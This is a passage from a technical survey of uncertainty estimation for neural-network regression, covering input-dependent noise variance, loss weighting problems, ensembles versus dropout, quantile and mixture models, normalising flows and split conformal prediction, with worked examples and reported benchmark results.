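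The networks in this study had already learned a noise term that varied with the input, so s only had to correct the overall size of their uncertainty. Scaling the dropout variance alone works much less well. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5 everywhere, and the dropout standard deviation is 0.1 for half the cases and 0.5 for the other half. If model error is negligible, s is about 36, and the scaled values are 3.6 and 18. The intervals are then too narrow for the first half and far too wide for the second, whereas adding a noise variance of 25 would make both almost exactly right. If the dropout variance is zero, as for a perfectly trained network on pure noise, scaling leaves it at zero.

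Scaling also leaves the order of the cases by variance unchanged. If a noisy case and a clean case have the same dropout variance, their variances are still equal after multiplication by s.

### When half the cases are noisier

One advantage of a constant noise value, as *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) points out, is that the network can't reduce the penalty for a poor prediction during training by raising its noise estimate for that case. But if the noise varies between cases, a single value can match the average and still be wrong for every case.

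Suppose half the inputs have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 5, and the network predicts the conditional mean perfectly. The average noise variance is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. Held-out errors and validation likelihood both lead to this value, which gives a 95% interval of ±7.07. One could also widen the interval until it covers 95% of held-out labels, as simple conformal methods do, which gives ±8.22. With bell-shaped noise, the coverage is as follows:

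| Interval | Coverage where noise is 1 | Coverage where noise is 5 | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±7.07 | over 99.9% | 84% | 92% |
| ±8.22 | over 99.9% | 90% | 95% |

The second interval passes a test of average coverage, but it is more than four times too wide for the clean half, where ±1.96 would be enough. In the noisy half, it misses twice as many labels as it should, because those cases need ±9.80. Since every case has the same interval, a user couldn't pick out the least reliable predictions to send to an expert. Adding the dropout variance would not separate the two halves, because with plenty of data that variance doesn't depend on the noise.

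## Training the network to predict noise that changes with the input

A network can avoid this problem by predicting a separate noise variance for each input. In the example of the two halves, it would learn a variance of 1 for the clean cases and 25 for the noisy ones, so the intervals would have the right width for both.

Nix and Weigend proposed such a network in 1994. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, describe the original design as two subnetworks that share only the inputs. One predicts the mean μ(x) and the other predicts the noise variance v(x). Most modern versions use a single network with one extra output for the variance. Because a variance must be positive, this output is often its logarithm, s = log v, and the program computes v = eˢ.

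### Learning the noise without noise labels

The training data contain no correct noise variances. Training instead looks for the means and variances that make the observed labels most probable. If the noise is bell-shaped, the probability density of a label y is

density = exp( −(y − μ)² / (2v) ) / √(2πv)

Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the negative log-likelihood of that label:

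NLL = ½ log v + (y − μ)² / (2v) + ½ log 2π

The first term penalises a large predicted variance. The second is large when the squared error is much larger than that variance. The last is a constant.

To see which variance gives the best balance, take n cases that share one predicted variance v, and hold their errors r fixed. Their total loss, without the constant, is

(n/2) log v + Σr² / (2v)

The derivative with respect to v is n/(2v) − Σr²/(2v²), which is zero at

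v = Σr² / n

For a group of similar cases, the best variance to predict is their mean squared error, because it gives the lowest average loss. For example, if four similar cases have errors of 1, −1, 3 and −3, the best variance is 5. The average loss is then 1.30, compared with 2.50 for a variance of 1 and 1.71 for a variance of 25.

Real cases rarely have identical inputs, so the network has to pool the errors of cases with similar inputs. It does this if its variance output changes only gradually from input to input. A very flexible variance output can instead match the squared error of each training case separately, which makes it a poor estimate of the noise.

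Even with perfect pooling, the variance output tends to count errors in the predicted mean as noise, because the squared errors contain both.

### Combining predicted noise with dropout

Kendall and Gal added dropout to a network of this kind. Each dropout pass returns a mean and a variance, and the law of total variance combines them:

predictive variance ≈ variance of the means across passes + average of the predicted variances

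Suppose three passes for one case give these outputs:

| Pass | Predicted mean | Predicted log variance | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 | 2.30 | 10 |

The prediction is 10. The variance of the means is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, and the average predicted variance is (1 + 4 + 10)/3 = 5. The predictive variance is therefore 5.67, and the standard deviation is 2.38. Assuming a normal predictive distribution, the 95% interval is 5.3 to 14.7. The variance of the means alone would give 8.4 to 11.6.

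The program must convert each log variance back into a variance before averaging. Averaging the three logarithms instead gives 1.23, which corresponds to a variance of 3.42 rather than 5.

### Kendall and Gal's depth experiments

Kendall and Gal tested the method by estimating the distance to every point in a photograph. One of their datasets, Make3D, has 400 training images and 134 test images, with true distances from a laser scanner. The network had a dropout rate of 20% and made 50 passes per image. The predicted noise was larger for distant objects, for reflective surfaces and at the edges where one object hides another. The dropout variance was larger for things that were rare in the training images, such as people.

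Predicting the noise reduced the average relative error on Make3D from 0.167 to 0.149 but barely changed the RMSE, which went from 3.92 to 3.93. Adding dropout passes as well raised the RMSE to 4.08. The RMSE may not have improved because the loss gives less weight to points with high predicted noise. Distant points are noisy, so they count for less in training, but they strongly affect the RMSE.

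Kendall and Gal also trained on a quarter and on half of the Make3D images, and tested some of the networks on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes:

| Training data | Test data | RMSE | Average noise term | Average model term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | not reported | 0.388 | 15.0 |
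| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | not reported | 0.461 | 4.87 |

With four times as much data, the model term fell by almost two thirds while the noise term stayed near 0.5. On the unfamiliar indoor scenes, the model term rose and the noise term fell slightly. A user who looked only at the predicted noise would therefore get no warning that the photographs were unlike the training data.

The model term fell even though the dropout rate was fixed, because new photographs add new kinds of scene, and training reduces the variation between masks on scenes that resemble the training data. This is consistent with the lemma about duplicated data, which concerns only exact copies.

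If the two variance terms are right, their sum should be close to the squared RMSE. For the three networks tested on Make3D, the sums are 8.2, 4.9 and 3.3, while the squared RMSEs are 33.2, 21.3 and 15.0. If both were in square metres, the predicted variance would be four to five times too small, and the intervals about half as wide as they should be.

The figures do not allow this comparison, though. Kendall and Gal give no units for the variances, and they used a loss based on absolute errors, so the noise output may not be a variance in the usual sense. The RMSE of 3.87 also matches their dropout network without a noise output, not the combined one. They computed the RMSE only for points within 70 metres but averaged the variances over all pixels, including those beyond 70 metres, where the dataset has no labels and the model term was especially large. The table is good evidence of how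 each term changes with the data, but not of whether the total has the right size.

### When the weighting helps and when it does harm

Training changes the predicted mean in proportion to the derivative of the loss, which is

(μ − y) / v

For the same error, a case with a small predicted variance therefore has more influence. If the network predicts noise standard deviations of 0.1 and 2 for two cases, the variances are 0.01 and 4, so the first case has 400 times the weight of the second.

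Weighting by 1/v is right if the predicted variances v are correct. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, with noise standard deviations of 0.1 and 2. The plain average of one reading from each has a standard deviation of 1.0, but weighting the readings by 1/v reduces it to 0.1. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that the same principle gives more accurate means in linear regression. *Halo* (2026) reports a similar benefit for neural networks that forecast time series, although its Gaussian version uses a modified loss with a milder weighting.

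The trouble starts when the variance is large because the predicted mean is poor. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with a simple wave:

y = 0.4 sin(2πx) + noise with a standard deviation of 0.01

A network trained on squared error learned the wave within 100,000 updates, but one trained on the negative log-likelihood had learned only part of it after 10 million. It predicted a nearly straight line through the rest, with a wide band of supposed noise around it.

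Early in training, the network fits a line through the wave, and the predicted variance adjusts to the errors. Where the network starts to follow the wave, the predicted variance can fall towards the true noise variance of 0.0001. Where it still predicts a flat line, the predicted variance stays near the mean squared error, which is about 0.4²/2 = 0.08. The well-fitted points therefore have up to 800 times the weight of the others, and training concentrates on them even more. Errors above and below the flat line also largely cancel, so training does little to bend it towards the wave.

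Sluijterman and colleagues add that the loss can have several local minima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. In their example, 100 labels scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another 100 scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model can use a different variance for each group but only one mean for both. A mean near 2 with a large variance for the second group is a local minimum, and so is a mean near 5 with a large variance for the first. The second solution has the lower loss, but training that starts near 2 will stay there.

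The cases that training neglects may be the important ones. Seitzer and colleagues trained networks to predict how an object moves in a simple simulation. Networks trained with the negative log-likelihood had an RMSE of 0.0192, compared with 0.0068 for those trained with squared error. Many of the cases with high predicted noise were physical interactions, which mattered most for the task.

#### How common is the problem?

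Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, did not find this problem in their own experiments on molecules, faces, house prices and songs. When they predicted people's ages from photographs, for example, all their training methods had an average error between 4.86 and 4.90 years. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when the likelihood on validation data was best, before the means had converged.

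That can't explain the wave, which the network still got wrong after 10 million updates. More likely, the danger depends on the noise level. If the labels contain very little noise, the variance for well-fitted cases can become tiny, so those cases outweigh the rest. With a lot of noise, the variance can't fall as far, so the weights stay more equal.

Results from *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* mostly support this explanation. On a naval dataset whose labels a network can predict almost perfectly, training with the negative log-likelihood raised the RMSE from 0.025 to 0.533, in units of the labels' standard deviation. On red wine quality, where the best RMSE was about 0.77, this loss made no difference. But the RMSE barely changed on one other dataset with very predictable labels, so low noise does not always cause the failure.

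### Variances that shrink towards zero

A second problem affects networks flexible enough to fit their training labels exactly. Jordahn and colleagues explain it with the derivative of the loss with respect to the variance:

(v − (y − μ)²) / (2v²)

If the error on a training label is zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to the variance v is 1/(2v), which is always positive. Training therefore keeps reducing v, and the loss, ½ log v, falls without limit.

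Suppose the true noise has a standard deviation of 1, but the network fits its training labels to within 0.01. The variance that best fits these errors is 0.0001. If the prediction for a new case then misses by 1, the second term of the negative log-likelihood is 1/(2 × 0.0001) = 5,000, whereas it would be 0.5 with the correct variance of 1.

In experiments by Jordahn and colleagues, the variances predicted by networks trained this way shrank almost to zero, and the networks' likelihoods on new data were extremely poor. The variances were often still in the right order, so multiplying them all by one factor fitted on held-out data, as Laves and colleagues did, produced useful intervals.

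### Weighting the loss by the predicted variance

Seitzer and colleagues proposed a small change to the loss that reduces the imbalance between cases. They multiply the negative log-likelihood of each case by v^β, where β is a number between 0 and 1, and treat this factor as a constant when computing derivatives. The derivative for the mean becomes

(μ − y) / v^(1 − β)

With β = 0 this is the ordinary negative log-likelihood, and with β = 1 its derivative with respect to the mean is the same as for squared error. With β = 0.5, each case's weight is inversely proportional to its standard deviation instead of its variance, so a case with noise of 0.1 gets 20 times the weight of a case with noise of 2, instead of 400 times. If a group of cases shares one variance, the best value for it is still their mean squared error.

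Seitzer and colleagues tested the loss on 12 standard datasets. The table counts those on which each version was statistically as good as the best method they tried:

| β | Weight of a case with noise 0.1 relative to one with noise 2 | Log-likelihood as good as the best | RMSE as good as the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 89 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 5 | 8 |
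| 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Plain squared error matched the best RMSE on all 12 datasets. Raising β therefore makes the means more accurate, but intermediate values give the best likelihood. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5.

That value doesn't always help. It lowered the RMSE from 2.25 to 1.12 on a dataset about the energy use of buildings. On a small dataset about the resistance of yachts, the average RMSE rose from 1.22 to 2.35, although the results varied a lot between runs. On indoor depth estimation, the RMSE improved from 0.385 to 0.379, but the log-likelihood fell from −4.5 to −7.5. The weighted loss is unsuitable for comparing models because its weights depend on each model's predicted variances. Seitzer and colleagues therefore compare models using the ordinary negative log-likelihood and the RMSE.

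### Fitting the mean first and smoothing the variance

According to Sluijterman and colleagues, Nix and Weigend recommended a simpler remedy in 1994, but later users often overlooked it. Training starts with a warm-up period in which the variance is fixed and the network learns only the mean, so all cases have equal weight until the mean is reasonable. After a warm-up, the network learned the wave that it had failed to learn with ordinary training.

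Sluijterman and colleagues also recommend separate weight penalties for the mean and the variance, because the noise often changes more smoothly than the mean. They support this with a linear model. If β₁ to βₚ are the true coefficients, the best penalty is proportional to

p / (β₁² + … + βₚ²)

The same formula applies to the coefficients of the log variance. If the noise is constant, those coefficients are all zero and the best penalty on them is infinite. The best penalty for the mean may still be small, in which case a single penalty can't suit both outputs.

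They illustrated the effect with a curve whose noise grew towards the ends. With too strong a penalty, the predicted noise was the same everywhere. With a moderate one, the network learned both the mean and the noise. With a weaker one, it fitted the curve badly on one side and predicted high noise there. With no penalty, it did not learn the mean at all.

The table shows their RMSEs on the energy and yacht datasets, with penalties chosen by cross-validation:

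| Training | Energy, same penalty | Energy, separate penalties | Yacht, same penalty | Yacht, separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance together from the start | 2.20 | 0.47 | 8.87 | 3.31 |
| Mean first, then both | 0.85 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Mean first, then only the variance | 0.81 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.71 |

Separate penalties were enough without a warm-up on the energy data, but the warm-up mattered more on the yacht data. The differences on the other five datasets were much smaller, and neither change clearly helped on Boston house prices. The best penalty for the variance was usually the same as the penalty for the mean or about ten times larger, and never smaller. Sluijterman and colleagues suggest making the variance penalty ten times larger for users who can't run a search.

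### Keeping the variance out of the mean's training

*Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* guarantees that predicting the variance does not affect the predicted mean. In a network whose two outputs share their early layers, this takes two changes. The first multiplies the loss's derivative with respect to the mean by the predicted variance v, which cancels the division by v and leaves the derivative of squared error. The second prevents the variance output from changing the shared layers. The network then makes the same updates to the mean at every step as a network without a variance output, provided both start from the same weights and see the data in the same order.

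Both changes are necessary. On the naval dataset, squared error gave an RMSE of 0.025, while the first change alone gave 0.207 and the second alone gave 0.581. The β-weighted loss with β = 1 makes only the first kind of correction, because its variance output can still alter the shared layers. Its RMSE was 0.026 on the naval dataset but 0.335 on Boston house prices, where squared error gave 0.304.

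The guarantee also means the network can't benefit from giving precise labels more weight. In one test on data about CRISPR-Cas13, a system that reduces gene activity by breaking down RNA, β = 0.5 gave an RMSE of 0.272, slightly lower than the 0.279 from squared error.

A network can also predict the mean accurately but the variance poorly. On Boston house prices, the network with separated training had an average log-likelihood of −17.4, compared with −2.0 for ordinary training. A model with the variance fixed at 1 scored −0.97. Such a low score usually means that some predicted variances were far too small, so this network's variances would need correcting before anyone used them for intervals.

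The shared layers may also lack the information needed to predict the noise. Jordahn and colleagues give an example with two inputs, in which the first determines the mean and the second determines only the size of the noise. The second input doesn't help a network predict the mean, so training for that task can leave it out of the later layers. A variance output that reads only the last layer then can't distinguish noisy cases from clean ones.

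### Fitting the variance on held-out data

To avoid both this loss of information and the shrinking variances, Jordahn and colleagues train a network on squared error, freeze it and then fit the variance on cases it has not seen. The errors on these cases have a realistic size, so the variance does not collapse. For each layer, they fit a simple linear function that predicts the variance from that layer's outputs. They then average the bell curves from all the layers, which have the same mean.

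They compared this method with five others. To make the comparison fair, they rescaled the variances of the other methods on the same held-out data. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better. It leaves out a variant of the ordinary negative log-likelihood that gave similar results:

| Task | One variance for all cases | Ordinary negative log-likelihood | β-weighted loss | Separated training | Variance fitted on held-out data |
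|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy of molecules | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
| Age from a photograph | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| California house prices | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Release year of songs | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.36 |

On the songs, the 0.25 difference between a single variance and the β-weighted loss means the typical density at the observed label was about 28% higher. Once rescaled, the β-weighted network did as well as or better than the held-out method on the two tabular datasets. On molecules and photographs, fitting the variance afterwards worked better. Separated training did worse than a single variance on those two tasks, possibly because its last layer had lost information about the noise.

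The held-out method needs little extra data. For one molecular property, 200 held-out cases were enough to beat the other methods. It also works with large networks that would take too much computation to retrain. For UMA, a network trained on 100 million molecular structures and several other datasets, it reduced the negative log-likelihood from 0.29, with one variance for every molecule, to −1.36. The design matters, however, because a single linear function of all the layers together gave 2.07, worse than using one variance.

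Adding the full dropout variance to the fitted variance would count part of the model's error twice, as it would with a constant fitted to held-out errors. For cases like those in the held-out set, the fitted variance alone should therefore be close to the right total. The dropout variance may still be useful as a separate warning about unfamiliar inputs.

### Deep ensembles

An ensemble of networks with different starting weights can also include predicted noise. In a deep ensemble, as Gillis and Trappenberg describe it, each network trains separately on the negative log-likelihood and outputs a mean and a variance. The formula is the same as for dropout, with networks in place of passes. The average predicted variance is the noise term, and the variance of the predicted means is the model term.

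Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, but making a prediction with them takes less than dropout with 50 passes. The main advantage is that separately trained networks can learn different functions where data are missing, as they did in the tests by Djupskås and colleagues.

Ensembles have the same training problems as their members. If every network fits the same region badly and predicts high noise there, averaging them won't correct the mean. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* found that separated training also improved ensembles and dropout networks considerably.

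#### What disagreement tells us about accuracy

Averaging several networks usually makes predictions more accurate, and simple algebra shows by how much. If μ̄ is the average of the members' means μₘ, then for any label

average of (y − μₘ)² = (y − μ̄)² + variance of the members' means

For example, suppose two networks predict 9 and 11 and the label is 13. Their squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. The squared error of their average prediction is 9, and the difference of 1 is the variance of 9 and 11. The model term therefore equals the amount by which averaging the predictions reduces the squared error, compared with the average squared error of the individual networks.

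This helps to interpret *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), a study of networks that make predictions from graphs, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Ensembles improved the negative log-likelihood only modestly, and almost all of the improvement came from more accurate predictions. The model term was close to zero, while the noise term was relatively large. The identity implies that averaging members that agree so closely can't improve accuracy much. The members may still share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that their means are right.

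#### Ensembles compared with dropout

Gillis and Trappenberg report that deep ensembles have consistently done better than approximate Bayesian methods in independent benchmarks, in accuracy and in the quality of their uncertainty estimates. They add that the advantage shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated, so some of it may come from correcting the size of the variance.

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) found the opposite ranking for uncertainty when it compared an ensemble of ten networks with a single network that learned its dropout rates, as in Concrete Dropout. Both used the same architecture and the same data from simulated crashes of a car's bumper beam. The ensemble's predictions were more accurate, but its intervals covered less than half as many test results as they should have. The dropout network's intervals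 covered all the test results, and it took a tenth as much computation to train.

Intervals with full coverage can be wider than necessary, and the study calls the dropout intervals conservative. The designs also varied in only two ways, which may have limited how much the ten networks' predictions could differ. The result still clearly shows that ensembles do not always give better intervals.

Predicting a variance for each case may matter more than choosing between dropout and an ensemble. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compared several models that estimate forest biomass from satellite data. In a region of Colombia, a dropout network had an RMSE of 0.203 on a logarithmic scale, but only 26% of the observations fell within one stated standard deviation of its predictions, compared with the 68% expected for normally distributed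 errors. The errors were typically about four times as large as the stated standard deviation.

An attentive neural process, a type of network that predicts a mean and a variance from nearby observations, had an RMSE of 0.199, almost the same as the dropout network's. On average, its errors matched its predicted standard deviations almost exactly, and 94% of observations fell within two standard deviations of the predicted mean. In four other regions, the dropout network's errors were again about four times too large for its uncertainty estimates. Because the two networks had similar RMSEs, more accurate predictions do not explain the difference in calibration. The variance output may not explain all of it, since the networks also differ in other ways.

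In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) gave both dropout and ensembles a predicted variance and used them to estimate blood pressure from optical pulse signals. Even with the noise included, the best method depended on how they expressed the uncertainty, which measure they used to judge it, and whether they judged reliability over the whole test set or within smaller groups of cases. Reliability within smaller groups is closer to what a doctor with one patient's reading needs.

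## Noise that is not bell-shaped: quantiles, mixtures and conformal intervals

Adding the right noise variance to the dropout variance corrects the size of the uncertainty but not the shape of the predicted distribution. Suppose a label is +1 or −1 with equal chance, whatever the inputs. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. A network that predicts a mean and a noise variance could get both right and still describe the labels badly. Its bell curve is highest at 0, a value that never occurs. Its 50% interval, from −0.67 to 0.67, contains no labels, and its 95% interval, from −1.96 to 1.96, contains all of them but is nearly twice as wide as necessary.

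Such labels occur when the inputs do not determine which of several outcomes will happen. A car approaching a junction may turn left or right, and the average of the two paths follows neither road.

### Predicting the ends of the interval

Quantile regression predicts the ends of an interval directly. The 5% quantile is the value that 5% of labels fall below, so the range from the 5% to the 95% quantile contains 90% of labels, whatever the shape of the noise.

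This helps most with lopsided noise. Suppose waiting times average 10 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and long ones rare. The 5% and 95% quantiles are 0.5 and 30 minutes. A bell curve with the same mean and variance gives a 90% interval from −6.4 to 26.4 minutes, which includes impossible negative waits and misses only long ones.

To learn the quantile at level α, the network trains on the pinball loss instead of squared error. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, define it for a label y and a prediction q as

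loss = α(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − α)(q − y) otherwise

For α = 0.95, a prediction that is too low costs 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the prediction up. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to q shows where it stops:

(1 − α) × P(y < q) − α × P(y > q) = P(y < q) − α

This is zero when a share α of the labels lies below q, which is the definition of the quantile. (The equality assumes that no label falls exactly on q.)

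Suppose the labels are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and α = 0.7. A prediction of 4 is too high for three labels, by 3, 2 and 1, and too low for one, by 1. The average loss is (0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1)/5 = 0.5. Predictions of 3 and 5 both have an average loss of 0.6. The best prediction is 4, the smallest label with at least 70% of the labels at or below it.

Existing networks need few changes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that one can replace the loss at the end of any model. Romano and colleagues used one network with two outputs, one for each end of the interval.

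The loss doesn't prevent the lower output from exceeding the upper one, a problem called quantile crossing. Crossing is rare when the levels are far apart, as 5% and 95% are, and sorting the outputs removes it. Extreme levels have a different problem because few training labels lie in the tails, as Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) describe in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*. With 1,000 examples, only about ten labels fall below the 1% quantile, and they are spread over all the inputs.

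A quantile network's intervals can also be too narrow on new data. Romano and colleagues found that their 90% intervals covered 88.5% of test labels on average across 11 datasets. They cite another study in which the coverage of nominal 95% intervals ranged from 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings.

For the label that is +1 or −1, the 5% and 95% quantiles are −1 and +1. The interval has the right ends but doesn't show that no labels fall between them. Predicting many quantiles would reveal the gap, because they would jump from −1 to +1 at the 50% level.

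### Mixtures of bell curves

A mixture density network, which Bishop proposed in 1994, can represent the gap directly. For each input, it outputs the weights π, means μ and standard deviations σ of K bell curves, called components. The predicted density of a label y is

p(y | x) = Σ πₖ N(y; μₖ, σₖ²)

where N is the height of a bell curve at y and the weights add up to one. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, as for a single bell curve.

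Suppose the labels scatter around −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The best single bell curve has an average negative log-likelihood of 1.42, while a mixture of two equally weighted bell curves reaches −0.19. The typical density at the observed label is therefore five times as high with the mixture.

The variance of this mixture is 1.01, of which 0.01 is within the components and 1 is between their means. The variance between the means is data noise here, because a single network predicts labels around both peaks. In an ensemble or across dropout passes, variance between the means counts as model uncertainty. To combine mixtures with dropout, we compute the mean and full variance of the mixture in each pass, then apply the law of total variance across the passes.

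A mixture can fit much better than a single bell curve when each case has many outputs. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* used artificial data with 16 outputs per case and up to three peaks. The true distribution had a negative log-likelihood of 23.0 (lower is better), compared with 24.7 for networks with five mixture components and 47.8 for networks with a single bell curve.

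Mixtures are harder to train than a single bell curve. Training often leads to mode collapse, in which one component covers several peaks and the others contribute little. *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (2019) found that mode collapse persisted even with special regularisation. *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (2026) changes how training updates the components. In a test with two bell curves in two dimensions, the new method separated the peaks that ordinary training had merged.

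Training can also fail numerically, because a component can shrink onto a single training label, just as the predicted variance of a single bell curve can shrink towards zero. *Deep Learning Framework for Enhanced Neutrino Reconstruction of Single-line Events* (2025), which estimates the paths of particles from a detector's signals, avoided instability by adding a small constant to σ. A *Technical report* (2020) on training these networks instead minimises an upper limit on the negative log-likelihood, which works better early in training, while the outputs still change a lot.

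### A random number as an extra input

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, produce complicated noise without choosing a number of peaks. Their network has an additional input z, a random number that stands for whatever the real inputs leave out:

y = f(x, z; W) + ε

Each case has its own z, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and ε is Gaussian noise. If the network learns to output −1 when z is negative and +1 when it is positive, it reproduces the two-valued label. The network is Bayesian, so its weights W have a probability distribution.

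Sampling can therefore separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Drawing many values of z and ε with one set of weights fixed gives the noise under that set. Averaging this over many sets of weights gives the noise term. Pooling all the samples gives the total uncertainty, and subtracting the noise term from it gives the model uncertainty.

Depeweg and colleagues do this with both the variance and the entropy, which is the average negative log density. For entropy, the difference is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much observing a new label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights.

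They tested the method on labels that follow one of two curves with equal chance:

y = 10 sin(x) + ε or y = 10 cos(x) + ε

The noise ε had a standard deviation of 1. Most of the 750 training points had small values of x, and few had large ones. At x = 0 the peaks are at 0 and 10, so the noise variance is 25 + 1 = 26. The curves cross near x = 0.79, where the variance is 1. Entropy falls much less, from 2.1 to 1.4, because it does not depend on the distance between two well-separated peaks.

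The network learned both peaks. Its noise term was lowest near the crossing and rose about equally on both sides, although one side had far more data. Its model term rose towards the right, where data were scarce. A correct separation of the two terms should give both results.

Separating noise from model uncertainty also helped to choose new training cases on two of three problems. On a problem whose noise varied in size, selecting cases by model uncertainty gave a test log-likelihood of −1.79, compared with −1.92 for selecting by total uncertainty. On the two-curve data the scores were almost equal, −2.04 and −2.06, because both kinds of uncertainty increased toward the right of the input range.

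Training becomes much harder because the program has to estimate a distribution for every weight and a plausible z for every training case. Depeweg and colleagues found that the separation depended on the approximation. One setting agreed with a slower, more exact method, but other settings did not. Their networks had only two layers of 20 units, so the results provide little evidence about large networks.

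### Flow-based models

A normalising flow also turns simple random numbers into labels, but every step is reversible. It starts from a bell curve and applies a series of transformations that depend on the input. Because the steps are reversible, the program can trace any label y back to its starting value z and compute the density exactly:

p(y | x) = p(z | x) × |dz/dy|

The last factor corrects for stretching. If the transformation doubles all distances, the density halves. A flow can produce two peaks by strongly stretching the middle of the bell curve, although some probability always remains between the peaks.

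Van Katwyk and Bergen (2025) combine a flow with Monte Carlo dropout in *HybridFlow*. They train the flow on the labels and take the variance of 100 samples from it as the noise term. They then train a separate network to predict the label from x and the flow's starting value z, and use its dropout variance as the model term. A poor noise estimate therefore can't distort the prediction by changing how much weight each training case gets, as it can when one network learns the noise and the prediction from a single loss.

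On indoor depth estimation, HybridFlow had a mean squared error of 0.058, almost the same as the 0.057 of the underlying network without an uncertainty estimate. The same kind of network trained with a Gaussian noise output had an error of 0.129. HybridFlow also had the best negative log-likelihood on 11 of 12 standard regression datasets.

These results are weaker evidence for flexible noise shapes than they seem. The Gaussian network's intervals for concrete strength were 177 units wide on average, but its RMSE was 6.1, so a 95% interval only about 24 units wide would have been enough. Rescaling those intervals might have removed much of the difference. HybridFlow's intervals, at 39.5 units, were also about twice as wide as its errors required.

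In its usual form, the masked autoregressive flow that Van Katwyk and Bergen use only shifts and scales each output, by amounts that depend on x and on the other outputs. With a single output, any number of these steps turns a bell curve into another bell curve. Nine of the 12 datasets have one output, so the flow's noise on those datasets is still Gaussian unless Van Katwyk and Bergen use a different version. If it is Gaussian, the improvement there would come from training the two parts separately. Summarising the samples by their variance also discards any peaks that the flow has learned, so a user who cares about the shape of the noise should keep the samples.

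Another concern is that during training, the program calculates the starting value z from the true label, so x and z together determine the label completely. For a new case, it has to use the average z for that input, which adds no information beyond x. The good accuracy on test data suggests that this mismatch did little harm in these experiments.

### Networks that disagree about peaks

Measuring model uncertainty by variance can also fail when the label distribution has several peaks. Suppose one network in an ensemble predicts −1 or +1 with equal probability, and another predicts a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Both means are 0, so the law of total variance gives a model uncertainty of zero. But the two predicted distributions are very different, and a single label near 0 would rule out the two-peaked one.

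*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* therefore chooses new cases by mutual information, as Depeweg and colleagues do. The entropy of a mixture of bell curves has no exact formula, so the paper computes a lower bound on the mutual information and selects the cases where that bound is highest.

It tested this on a simulation of five particles, each of which sits in one of two wells until random forces push it into the other. An ensemble of eight mixture density networks started with 100 labelled cases and added 1,000. Selecting cases by mutual information gave a negative log-likelihood of 71, compared with 122 for selecting by the variance between the predicted means and 518 for random selection. In two other simulations, a method that spread its choices across the inputs did about as well as mutual information. The inputs in those simulations showed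 where the number of peaks changed, so the advantage of mutual information seems to depend on peaks that the inputs don't reveal. The paper did not test the method on real data.

### Split conformal prediction

All of these models can be wrong about the noise. Split conformal prediction corrects their intervals with held-out data and does not need to know the shape of the noise. With 99 held-out cases and a target of 95%, it works as follows:

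1. Set aside 99 cases, called the calibration set, and train the network on the rest.
2. Compute the absolute error of the network's prediction for each of the 99 cases.
3. Sort the errors and take the 95th smallest.
4. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus this error.

With n calibration cases, the rank is the target coverage multiplied by n + 1, rounded up. For 99 cases and a 95% target, the rank is 0.95 × 100 = 95. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases, because with fewer the rank would exceed n.

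The calculation uses n + 1 because the new case also has an error, which makes 100 in all. If the new case is no different from the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the label when the rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of exactly 95% if no errors are tied. This holds for any network, but an inaccurate one gets wide intervals.

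Its main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy it, but house prices from next year or patients from a new hospital may not. The calibration cases must also be separate from the training data. When Dewolf and colleagues used the same data for training and calibration, coverage fell sharply for some models because errors on training labels are too small.

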